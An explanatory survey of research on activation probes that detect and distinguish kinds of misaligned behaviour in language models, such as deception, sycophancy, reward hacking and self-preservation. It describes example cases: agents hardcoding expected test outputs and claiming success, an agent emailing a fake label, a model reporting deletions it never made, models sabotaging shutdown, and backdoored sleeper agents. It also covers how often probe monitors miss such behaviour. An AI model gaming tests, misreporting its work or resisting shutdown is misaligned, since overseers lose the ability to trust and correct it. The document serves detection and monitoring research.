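# Testing whether a language model's internal representations separate different kinds of misaligned behaviour

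## Activations, probes and the question being asked

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to be helpful and honest, but the models sometimes mislead users, agree with whatever a user believes (sycophancy), or cheat on a test they could have taken honestly. Researchers call this misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended.

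Reading a model's output does not always expose misaligned behaviour, because a lie can look exactly like a true answer. So researchers also use small classifiers called probes to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Probes can often detect one kind of misbehaviour, but it is much less clear whether the internal representations of deception, sycophancy and sabotage are the same, different or partly shared.

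### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts with a stored vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the token's embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, called the residual stream. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token is an activation.

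If vectors had only two entries, an embedding of (1, 0), a first-layer output of (0.5, 2) and a second-layer output of (1.5, −1) would add up to an activation of (3, 1). Real activations have hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. Layers also move information between tokens, so an activation contains information about the preceding text, and the same word can have different activations after different instructions.

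Probe builders use this. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) put the same unfinished sentence, "The blue whale is the...", after two instructions, one to play an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the text usually breaks off before it becomes true or false. Because the words being examined are identical in both versions, any difference in their activations comes from the instruction.

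### Two ways to build a probe

The cheapest way to turn such pairs into a detector is to average. Take the mean activation of the deceptive examples, subtract the mean of the honest ones, and the result is the difference-of-means direction:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

If the deceptive examples average (4, 3) and the honest ones average (1, 2), the direction is the difference, (3, 1). A new activation's score is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. An activation of (2, 2) scores 3·2 + 1·2 = 8. The honest average scores 5 and the deceptive average scores 15, so 8 is on the honest side of the midpoint, 10.

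A logistic-regression probe also scores an activation x by a weighted sum, but an optimiser chooses the weights. It adjusts a weight vector w and an offset b to bring σ(w·x + b) close to 1 for misbehaviour and close to 0 for good behaviour, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) pointed out in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how models represent true and false statements. Suppose true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and something irrelevant, such as the topic, also shifts every activation along (1, 1) by up to two steps either way. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth varies. It misclassifies some statements, because a true one can land at (−1, −2) and a false one at (1, 2). The direction (1, −1) cancels the effect of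 topic, so every true statement scores 1 and every false one −1. Logistic regression tends towards (1, −1), which is a better classifier but a worse estimate of the direction in which truth varies.

Marks and Tegmark found that the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but intervening on the difference-of-means directions changed the model's output more. Anyone comparing the directions for two behaviours therefore needs to know which method produced them.

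### From many tokens to one score

A reply has many tokens and the probe has to give one verdict, so somebody must choose how to pool them. The usual default is the mean. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the mean-pooled linear probe as

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n the number of tokens. Averaging the activations first and scoring afterwards gives the same number. Taking the highest-scoring token instead, or only the last token, can give a very different one. If five tokens score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, the mean is 1 while the maximum and the last token both give 5. Attention pooling uses a weighted average and lets training set the weights.

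No pooling rule works best for every task. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried six rules for recognising conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Attention, softmax (an average weighted towards high-scoring tokens) and the plain mean did best. The last token did poorly, probably because the evidence is spread across the whole conversation. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that last-token probes did better than mean-pooled ones. In their data a professor claims that the city of Bishkek is in Germany, and the sycophantic reply differs from the candid one only in the country it names at the end. Mean pooling dilutes that one word with all the words the replies share.

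### What AUROC measures, and what it hides

Most results in this field are AUROC figures, which give the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two deceptive replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

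AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales. A monitor in use does need one, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to 1%. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues likewise found only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, against 55% for the best language model they used as a monitor. A first filter that hands doubtful cases to a more expensive reviewer can tolerate a false-alarm rate above 1%, but a system that blocks users on its own cannot.

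### Steering

Researchers can also use a direction v to change the model's behaviour, which is called steering. They add a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model runs, replacing an activation x with x + αv. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a difference-of-means vector for sycophancy and then asked the model about eating only dessert at every meal. The model called it a great idea when they added twice the vector at layer 13, but when they subtracted the same amount, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

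Steering tests whether changing the activations along a direction changes what the model does, which a detection score does not show. The best detector is often not the best steering vector. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments on a single eight-billion-parameter model, logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high-stakes conversations on unfamiliar data. Difference of means was best at steering those two, measured by how far it shifted the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a transcript. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, perhaps because of where the telltale word appears. For deception and high stakes on unfamiliar data, steering barely changed the text the model wrote, even where it changed the model's verdicts.

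### Detection, separation and sharing

The claim that a model "represents" deception, or represents deception and sycophancy "differently", could be about detection, separation or sharing. Detection means telling misbehaviour from good behaviour. Separation means telling one kind of misbehaviour from another. Sharing means that two kinds have a component in common, so that what identifies one also identifies the other. People easily confuse these and use evidence for one as evidence about another.

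The answer to all three questions can be yes, as in this two-dimensional example. Let activations average (0, 0) for good behaviour, (3, 1) for misbehaviour of kind A and (3, −1) for kind B. The first entry separates both kinds from good behaviour, since it averages 3 for each of them and 0 for good behaviour. The second entry averages 1 for A and −1 for B, so it tells them apart. The difference-of-means directions for A and B are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which share the component (3, 0).

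Real activations scatter around their averages. Suppose each entry scatters independently, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and we build a difference-of-means probe from examples of good behaviour and kind A alone. Its AUROC is 0.99 for A against good behaviour, 0.96 for B against good behaviour, and only 0.67 for A against B. A probe on the second entry reaches 0.92 for A against B, so the activations contain information that separates the two kinds. The first probe makes little use of that information because it was built to detect misbehaviour rather than to tell A from B.

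Other arrangements give other combinations of answers. Good behaviour stays at (0, 0) in each of these:

| Kind A | Kind B | Can one linear probe detect both? | Can a probe tell A from B? | Is there a shared component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | yes | yes | yes |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | yes | no | yes |
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | yes | yes | no |
| (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | no | yes | no |

The arrangement with A at (3, 0) and B at (0, 3) is the misleading one, because the two kinds have no direction in common but one probe can still detect both. A probe trained on both kinds can learn the direction (1, 1), which gives each a score of 3, and it will look like a general misbehaviour detector. A probe trained on A alone gives B a score of 0, the same as good behaviour. A single probe that detects many kinds is therefore weak evidence that they share a representation if its training data included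 all of them.

Marks and Tegmark found opposite directions, like those in the bottom row, in a real model. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along its opposite. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both sets separated along a common direction. So whether two things share a representation can depend on the model. Marks and Tegmark saw similar shifts from layer to layer within one model.

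It can also depend on the choice of good behaviour. Keep A at (3, 0) and B at (0, 3), where they shared nothing, and swap in a different set of good examples that happens to average (−3, −3), maybe because those texts are shorter or come from another source. The two difference-of-means directions become (6, 3) and (3, 6), which point largely the same way. Nothing about the misbehaviour has changed. The new common part is just whatever distinguishes both sets of bad examples from this particular set of good ones. (All of these drawings also assume that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the first place, which is itself open to doubt.)

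### Why the answer matters

AI developers already use probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a reviewing model and an investigative agent. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect one kind of misuse by users, requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they cost little to run, since the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor.

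If different kinds of misbehaviour share a component, one probe could catch kinds that nobody thought to list. Anthropic tested a similar idea on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then pursue a hidden harmful goal. The researchers built a probe from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The probe's AUROC was above 99%, even though they used no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour to build it. The result is encouraging, but a flaw that researchers install on purpose may be easier to detect than one that arises by itself.

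Detection is harder if the different kinds of misbehaviour share no component. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, a study of the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training on bad examples, compares this to whack-a-mole, because developers would have to deal with each behaviour separately and could never be sure they had covered them all. Running the extra probes takes very little compute. The main difficulties are false alarms and collecting examples of every kind, which requires knowing the kinds beforehand. Ten independent monitors that each misfire on 1% of harmless conversations will together flag nearly 10% of them. Keeping the total to 1% would mean setting each monitor to about 0.1%, and in the *AgentDecept* results a probe can lose many cases when its threshold tightens only from 2% to 1%.

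Separate representations are useful because a specialised probe can show which kind of misbehaviour is under way, such as concealment or flattery, so an investigator knows where to look first. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* takes this approach with 18 indicators of misaligned thinking, which its probes detect across five kinds of misbehaviour with an AUROC of 0.935 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Specialised probes may also detect better. Across the ten deception datasets of Natarajan and colleagues, a probe with a generic honest-or-deceptive instruction averaged 0.689, the best single all-purpose probe averaged 0.721, and the best specialised probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. They chose the specialised probes after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit, and a monitor that must use a probe chosen in advance could score well below it.

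## How kinds of misaligned behaviour are defined and chosen

Training a separate probe for each kind of misbehaviour requires a list of kinds, and the published lists differ. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* includes self-preservation among the five misbehaviours its probes should detect. *AgentDecept* treats it as a pressure that may push an agent into misleading its user. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. It classes self-preservation as a subcategory of deception, and deception as a form of reward hacking. A finding that self-preservation and deception share a direction would therefore mean something different under each list, and would be unsurprising under *RH-Detect*'s.

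A behaviour family is a group of behaviours that researchers treat as one kind. Lists of these families differ mainly because some researchers sort behaviours by the outward act, while others sort by the motive or pressure behind it, the thought process, or which behaviours tend to rise and fall together.

### Sorting by the act

Acts are the easiest to observe. *AgentDecept* gives agents everyday tasks in simulated applications and sorts their misleading reports into three types. Falsification is an explicit claim that the record of the run contradicts. Concealment leaves out an important fact the agent already knew while implying that the report is complete. Equivocation plays down a problem the agent had already seen, or describes it evasively.

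These definitions don't depend on what the agent wanted. Sorting acts by them assumes that acts which look alike have something in common inside the model, which may be false. An act counts as concealment or equivocation only if the agent already knew about the problem, but any claim that contradicts the record counts as falsification. The falsification family can therefore include careless overclaiming as well as lies.

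### Sorting by motive or pressure

Experimenters can't observe a model's motive directly, but they can control the pressure it is under. *AgentDecept* has 477 task variants, built from 257 tasks, that cover six sources of pressure: orders from an authority, threats to the agent's future use, a sponsor's interests, corrupted tools or files, a user's preference or false premise (labelled sycophancy in the benchmark), and limits on how much the agent can check. Each variant has a matching version without the pressure.

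The benchmark rightly keeps pressures separate from deception labels. An agent may never encounter the pressure, for instance if it finishes before a scheduled message arrives, or it may encounter the pressure and stay honest. If researchers used the six pressures as families, a probe could tell the families apart by recognising a threatening message, without detecting anything about deception.

Natarajan and colleagues took their 16 deception types from a 1991 book on human performance edited by Druckman and Bjork. Four concern what the deceiver states: overt lies, white lies, partial truths and exaggeration. The others are forgery, counterfeit, impersonation, hoax, bluff, trick, pretense, evasion, concealment, false alarm, backstab and dishonesty under pressure. The types are defined by different criteria, such as the deceiver's motive (white lies), what the deceiver makes (forgery) or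 whom the deceiver betrays (backstab), so one act can belong to several types.

Natarajan and colleagues had a language model write an honest and a dishonest instruction for each type. "Hoax" is thus defined, in effect, by the studied model's activations when an instruction describes a hoax. Sixteen instructions need not produce sixteen different internal states, and the resulting probes' scores fell into far fewer than sixteen groups.

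### Sorting by thought process

*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* uses 18 indicators, based on the idea that different misbehaviours are made up of smaller mental steps. The five misbehaviours are strategic deception, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), self-preservation, covert sabotage of code, and sycophancy. An indicator can occur in more than one of them, and a conversation can contain several indicators, so overlap between the kinds of misbehaviour is not much of a problem.

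It is hard to find out which thought process took place. An automated pipeline generates the training conversations for the 18 probes, so an indicator is primarily something that a generated text was supposed to display. Written reasoning is another source of labels. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* labels the reasoning and the output of every turn separately as safe or unsafe. This distinguishes a model that recognises a violation in its reasoning but commits it anyway from a model whose reasoning and reply are both unsafe, even if the two replies are identical. But models can also reason without writing it down, as Natarajan and colleagues point out, so labels taken from written reasoning can miss part of the thought process.

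### Sorting by what rises together: EMERGE

Researchers can also use data to group behaviours, putting two in the same family if whatever increases one also increases the other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a benchmark that makes this possible for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow set of bad examples such as insecure code. Researchers usually report emergent misalignment as a single rate of bad answers to a small set of open questions. EMERGE measures eight behaviours separately: deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, anti-human sentiment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its 3,202 test items come from existing benchmarks, with about 400 for each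 behaviour.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, separately on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models. The datasets include insecure code, wrong answers in mathematics, sycophantic replies, and bad advice on subjects from car repair to law. They did not count test items on the same subject as the training data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained to do so has only learnt its task.

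They also trained control models. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control was trained on the same prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones, so any change it shared with its counterpart would come from the subject or format. Averaged over the eight behaviours, the models trained on bad data shifted towards misbehaviour by 0.233, while the controls hardly changed (−0.023). The exception was a Ministral model trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.275. The secure code dataset is the only control dataset that does not reuse its counterpart's prompts.

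Each figure is a rise in the rate of misbehaviour as a fraction of the room left for it to rise:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. This matters most for deception, which was common to begin with. Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers to 70% of the deception items before any fine-tuning, so an average rise of only 12 percentage points became a shift of 0.425.

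Two language models judged the answers, by rules that depended on the behaviour. For deception, sycophancy, hallucination and discrimination, the judges compared each answer with a reference, such as the correct fact. For the other four behaviours, a good answer was a refusal or another harmless reply. The misalignment rate counts refusals in the total for these four behaviours, but excludes them for the first four because a refusal can't be compared with the reference. For example, if a model gives 100 coherent answers, of which 50 are refusals and 20 are misaligned, the rate is 20% for dangerous content but 40% (20 out of 50) for sycophancy.

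Borrowing these families to train probes can confound comparisons between them. Good and bad examples of dangerous content often differ in whether the model refused, so a probe can do well by detecting refusals. That shortcut is much less useful for sycophancy, where both the good and the bad example answer the question. Dangerous content and sycophancy could then appear to have separate representations only because one set of examples contains refusals and the other does not.

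The eight-part profile showed differences that the single rate did not. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions most often used to measure emergent misalignment. In 68% of those pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and the largest gap was usually in deception.

So do the eight behaviours amount to eight kinds? To find out, Domingues and colleagues described each of the 104 fine-tuned models by its eight shifts, subtracted the average for its training dataset, and computed the correlations between behaviours. The eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix measure how much variation lies along each independent axis. The effective number of dimensions, known as the participation ratio, is

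D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The measure ranges from 1, if all eight behaviours vary together, to 8, if they are unrelated. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when the behaviour labels were shuffled. A single axis along which all eight behaviours rise together accounts for 77.5% of the variation. An axis that is mostly deception accounts for another 9.8%, and one that is mostly CBRN accounts for 4.1%.

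This looks like evidence for one large family with deception partly outside it, but subtracting each dataset's average leaves only the differences between models. The models differed enormously in how much the fine-tuning affected them at all, from an average shift of 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method simply had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture. If one model absorbs the training and another does not, all eight behaviours will be higher in the first, however they relate to each other inside it. The subtraction also removes any tendency of insecure code to produce one mixture of misbehaviour and bad medical advice another. The low number is therefore good evidence that some models are more susceptible across the board, and weak evidence that the eight behaviours have a common cause. (Height and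 vocabulary rise together in children too.)

### A case that belongs to two families

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a function that sorts documents into clusters. The agent finds out which clusters the tests expect, hard-codes them as the output, and reports that the function works. The agent has both gamed the tests and misled the programmer.

*RH-Detect*, which combines data from 11 sources, includes nearly the same hardcoding and classifies it as evaluation gaming, one of five forms of reward hacking. Another form is deception, and the example given is an agent that reads the answer to a word puzzle from a file and then invents plausible guesses. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, would classify the hardcoding as visible-test overfitting, which it distinguishes from tampering with the tests.

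Under *AgentDecept*'s definitions, hardcoding the expected outputs is not itself deception. Whether the agent deceives depends on what it reports. "I implemented the clustering" is falsification. "All tests pass" is true, so it is not falsification, but it may count as concealment for leaving out the hardcoding, or as equivocation for being evasive about it. If the agent adds "I hardcoded the expected outputs", it has hacked the tests but has not deceived anyone.

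Mixed cases like this are common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and cheat, mostly on larger or harder tasks. In one *AgentDecept* run, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename, emailed it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. That run scored higher on task completion than one in which the agent admitted the failure.

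How researchers label such cases can determine the result of a separation test. Suppose activations have two entries, and that gaming a test (a hack) adds 3 to the first while misleading the user adds 3 to the second. Honest work is then at (0, 0), an admitted hack at (3, 0), a lie about honest work at (0, 3) and a concealed hack at (3, 3), and we assume all four are equally common. The two behaviours have nothing in common in this example. The table shows what a researcher would find when measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.

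| Label for concealed hacks | Comparison | Reward-hacking direction | Deception direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward hacking only | each family with honest work | (3, 1.5) | (0, 3) | 0.45 |
| deception only | each family with honest work | (3, 0) | (1.5, 3) | 0.45 |
| both | each family with honest work | (3, 1.5) | (1.5, 3) | 0.80 |
| both | each label with all cases that lack it | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |

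With single labels, the similarity of 0.45 comes entirely from how annotators labelled the concealed hacks. Single labels also limit how well any probe can tell the two families apart. If annotators assign concealed hacks to one family or the other at random, even a perfect probe will match their labels on only half of those cases on average, so its expected accuracy is at most 83%.

Giving concealed hacks both labels makes the two directions harder to separate if each family is then compared with honest work, because the same examples enter both averages. When the four kinds of case are equally common, comparing all cases that have a label with all cases that lack it recovers the directions correctly. When they are not, a regression on both labels does so. Both methods require some admitted hacks or lies about honest work in the data. If every hack is concealed and every lie conceals a hack,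 the data contain only honest work and concealed hacks, and no labelling scheme can recover the two directions.

Because *RH-Detect* classifies deception as a type of reward hacking, the useful comparison is between deception and a sibling category such as evaluation gaming. Researchers can look for components that distinguish the siblings from one another. They can also look for a component that all the siblings share and harmless cases lack, which would support the parent category. However, a hierarchy can invalidate a test on a family left out of training, because examples of that family may remain under a sibling's label. If researchers remove "deception" from the training data but keep concealed hacks filed under evaluation gaming, the data still contains deception.

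### The objection to human-like labels

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to how researchers use words like deception, scheming and self-preservation. These words come from descriptions of human minds and have no agreed formal definition, so studies define the same word differently and can test for it in very different ways. For example, one benchmark of situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) consists of agent tasks on a Linux system, while another consists largely of written questions.

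Gupta and colleagues' more serious complaint is that one behaviour can have many causes. A model that appears to deceive may be following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a learned habit of finishing the task, or pursuing a goal of its own. They cite a study in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Follow-up work traced much of this apparent self-preservation to unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task. A probe trained on such transcripts as examples of self-preservation might learn to recognise confusing instructions instead.

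Gupta and colleagues do not want to abandon the words. They want each study to tie them to something measurable, for instance by defining deception as output that systematically lowers an evaluator's accuracy. They also distinguish evidence about what a model does, evidence about the effects of that behaviour, and evidence about its cause, and they would reserve claims about intent for studies with evidence about causes. (Three of them, Fluri, Chen and Hedström, also supervised the work on EMERGE, which gives each behaviour its own scoring rule.)

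One reply is that a label need not refer to a human mental state, as long as it predicts something. Gupta and colleagues partly agree, accepting that intuitive terms help researchers see what to look for and that a trait like goal-directedness may emerge from optimisation in both animals and machines. On this view, researchers can test a label by checking whether a change in some of the behaviours it groups together predicts a change in the others.

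EMERGE's results allow a rough version of that test. Its items on abusive content come from four sources, and fine-tuning shifted every set by a similar amount, between 0.14 and 0.24. The shifts for sycophancy varied much more. The tendency to match a user's politics rose by 0.248 and agreement with a user's wrong answer by 0.125, but the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" rose by only 0.005. Knowing that fine-tuning has made a model more sycophantic about politics would therefore be little help in predicting whether it will stand by a correct answer.

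The right defence of these labels seems to be that they predict behaviour, but this defence is incomplete. A label can predict well because its examples share something incidental, such as a request to play a role, and then the original objection still applies. Even a label that predicts behaviour perfectly may correspond to several internal representations, so probing is still necessary.

### What a usable family needs

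Each kind of misaligned behaviour needs a written definition that another researcher could apply to a new transcript, including what the definition excludes. For example, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts editing the test file as reward hacking, even if the agent's code turns out to be correct, but does not count only reading the file. Researchers may disagree with this definition, but it is clear. A name alone, such as "trick", gives an annotator much less guidance.

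The examples of each behaviour should come from several independent sources, so that at least one source can be kept out of the training data. EMERGE uses only one benchmark for each of three of its eight behaviours: discrimination, anti-human sentiment and deception. All 400 deception items come from MASK, which puts models under pressure to lie, so the separate deception axis in the EMERGE analysis may partly reflect features specific to MASK.

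Real cases of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so *AgentDecept* added to its probe data dialogues that a language model wrote from 12 scenario templates. A probe that seems to distinguish concealment from falsification in this data might partly be distinguishing invented dialogues from real runs.

Each family also needs harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones in everything except the misbehaviour. *AgentDecept*'s pressure-free twins come close, but they also lack the text that conveys the pressure, so an honest report under the same pressure is a better match. Natarajan and colleagues included seven kinds of non-deceptive behaviour as controls, among them jokes, role-play and hallucination, which help to show whether a probe reacts to any falsehood. EMERGE counts hallucination as one of its eight misbehaviours, so the same reply could be a harmless case in one study and a harmful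 one in the other. EMERGE's controls are matched models, which show that the bad training answers caused the change, but a probe builder would still have to collect good and bad replies to the same prompts.

Finally, a study needs evidence that the behaviour occurred, because a prompt designed to provoke a lie does not always produce one. *AgentDecept* checks each report against a log of what the agent did and saw, and treats the agent as knowing the result of an action only from the following turn. In one run, the log showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had used up its query quota and deleted nothing, although it reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads.

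A judge's opinion alone is much weaker evidence. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers with different judges and thresholds, the measured rate of emergent misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also audited DeceptionBench, a benchmark whose makers report 97.1% agreement with human raters, and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. For lies that leave no log, researchers have to establish separately what the model believed, because a false answer might only show that the model did not know the true one. MASK elicits this belief with an additional prompt.

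## How to measure whether two behaviours are represented differently

A researcher can compute one direction per behaviour family from the model's activations on good and bad examples of that family, then measure how much the directions differ. Several measures are available, and they can give conflicting results on the same activations. Each measure also needs a null, the value it would take if the families were unrelated, which is far from zero for some measures.

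### Cosine between directions

The most common measure is the cosine:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several traits at once, gives the cosines between 13 trait directions, averaged over many points in the model. Most are small, but deception and dishonesty have a cosine of 0.76, and honesty and dishonesty about −0.52. If honesty and dishonesty were opposite ends of one axis and the two directions contained nothing else, their cosine would be −1.

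The cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d for activations with d entries. For 8,192 entries that is 0.011, so a cosine of 0.05 is more than four standard deviations from zero. But exceeding this baseline is weak evidence that two directions are related, because real activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which compares probes for several kinds of truth and lying, reports that its data have an effective dimension below 100 (below 200 in the appendix) out of 8,192.

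Shuffling the good and bad labels and recomputing the directions gives a stricter null distribution. If the activations vary evenly over 100 dimensions, the cosines between difference-of-means directions from shuffled labels have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a cosine of 0.05 could easily arise by chance.

Low cosines are also hard to interpret, because sampling noise can hide a shared direction. Suppose two behaviours have the same direction, with class averages 3 apart, and each of the 8,192 entries varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher estimates each behaviour's direction from 100 good and 100 bad examples, the two estimates will have a cosine of only about 0.05, because the combined noise across thousands of entries is much larger than the difference between the averages. With 10,000 examples per class, the cosine would be about 0.85. A sensible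 precaution is to split each behaviour's examples in half, estimate a direction from each half, and compute the cosine between the two estimates, which shows how high a cosine the data could produce.

Two probes that detect the same thing can also have a low cosine, because a model can carry the same signal in more than one direction. If the first two entries of an activation always carry the same signal, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) detect it equally well but have a cosine of 0. In real models, Ying and colleagues found five directions, all at right angles to one another, that each separated truth from falsehood well across all their datasets.

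### What a common component does to the cosines

Adding the same vector to unrelated directions makes them look alike. If each direction is c + e, where c is common to all and the e parts are unrelated and equally long, then every cosine is

|c|² / (|c|² + |e|²)

With c three times as long as e, that comes to 0.9.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model 948 descriptions of social pressure, each under four personas. One persona agrees out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict, while the fourth is neutral and disagrees when it should. The average activations for the three sycophantic personas had pairwise cosine similarities of about 0.99, because almost everything in an activation comes from material the prompts share. After they subtracted the neutral persona's activation for the same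 situation, the similarity fell to 0.87 for warmth and conflict avoidance, 0.75 for warmth and approval, and 0.63 for approval and conflict avoidance.

Even these figures contain a common component, because all three directions start from the same neutral average. If four personas were all equally far from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the directions from one to the other three would meet at 60°. Their cosines would be 0.5 even though no two personas were especially close. A cosine of 0.63 is only slightly above that baseline.

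A researcher can go further and subtract the average of the three directions from each of them. If the directions are first scaled to equal length, the cosines of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.63 become −0.02, −0.58 and −0.80. The resulting vectors add up to zero, so they must point away from one another on the whole, which changes the null value too. For k equally distant families, the null cosine is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three.

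Both sets of cosines are correct. The first helps show whether one detector could detect all three personas, and the second helps show whether a probe could identify which persona is active. If a paper reports only one set, the same activations can look like a single behaviour or three opposed ones, depending on which set it reports. The same applies to models fine-tuned on different narrow tasks, since their activations may all shift in the same direction.

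### Spread between and within classes

Cosines ignore scatter. Two families can have averages in different places and still overlap almost completely. The Fisher ratio takes this into account:

F = variance between the class averages / variance within the classes

When a researcher computes the ratio over all the activation entries of many examples, shuffled labels give a value near zero. Shuffled labels can give a much larger value along a direction fitted to the same examples, because if activations have more entries than there are examples, some direction will usually separate even randomly labelled classes perfectly. The researcher therefore has to compute the ratio along a fitted direction using examples that were not used to choose it.

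The Fisher ratio can be low even when a classifier separates the classes perfectly. In Jain and colleagues' data, the ratio was 0.42 at layer 14 and 1.64 at layer 18, yet linear probes identified the persona with 100% accuracy on held-out situations from layer 14 onwards. This can happen because a classifier can rely on the few entries that differ between classes, while all the other entries still add to the spread within each class, which lowers the ratio.

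The ratio can also be very large when the direction is of little use on other data. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers. The ratio reached 767 in Gemma-2-9B. Probes separated the two copies' activations almost perfectly in all five models, but their AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of similar questions. The ratio measures how tight and far apart the clusters are in one dataset, and those clusters may depend on the dataset's wording.

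### A classifier that has to name the family

Training a classifier to say which family an example belongs to is a direct test of separation. Its accuracy can mislead, however, so the result should include a confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier gives each label to each kind of example. Suppose a classifier recognises agreement but can't distinguish sycophantic agreement (with a user's false claim) from genuine agreement (with a true one). On 100 examples of each kind it might do this:

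| True kind | Labelled sycophantic agreement | Labelled genuine agreement | Labelled disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Genuine agreement | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A classifier given equal numbers of sycophantic agreements, genuine agreements and disagreements can reach 67% accuracy, twice the chance level, by identifying every disagreement and guessing between the two kinds of agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in the early layers of Qwen3-30B. Between layers 5 and 15, the paper's directions appeared to separate the two kinds of agreement, with AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.8. However, each AUROC compared one behaviour with all other examples, including disagreement, and the confusion matrices showed that these layers mainly separated agreement from disagreement.

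Average accuracy can also hide a family that the classifier identifies no better than chance. Jain and colleagues asked a language model to identify which of five personas a reply came from, using only the reply. It was right 57.8% of the time overall. It recognised 72% of the approval-seeking replies but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

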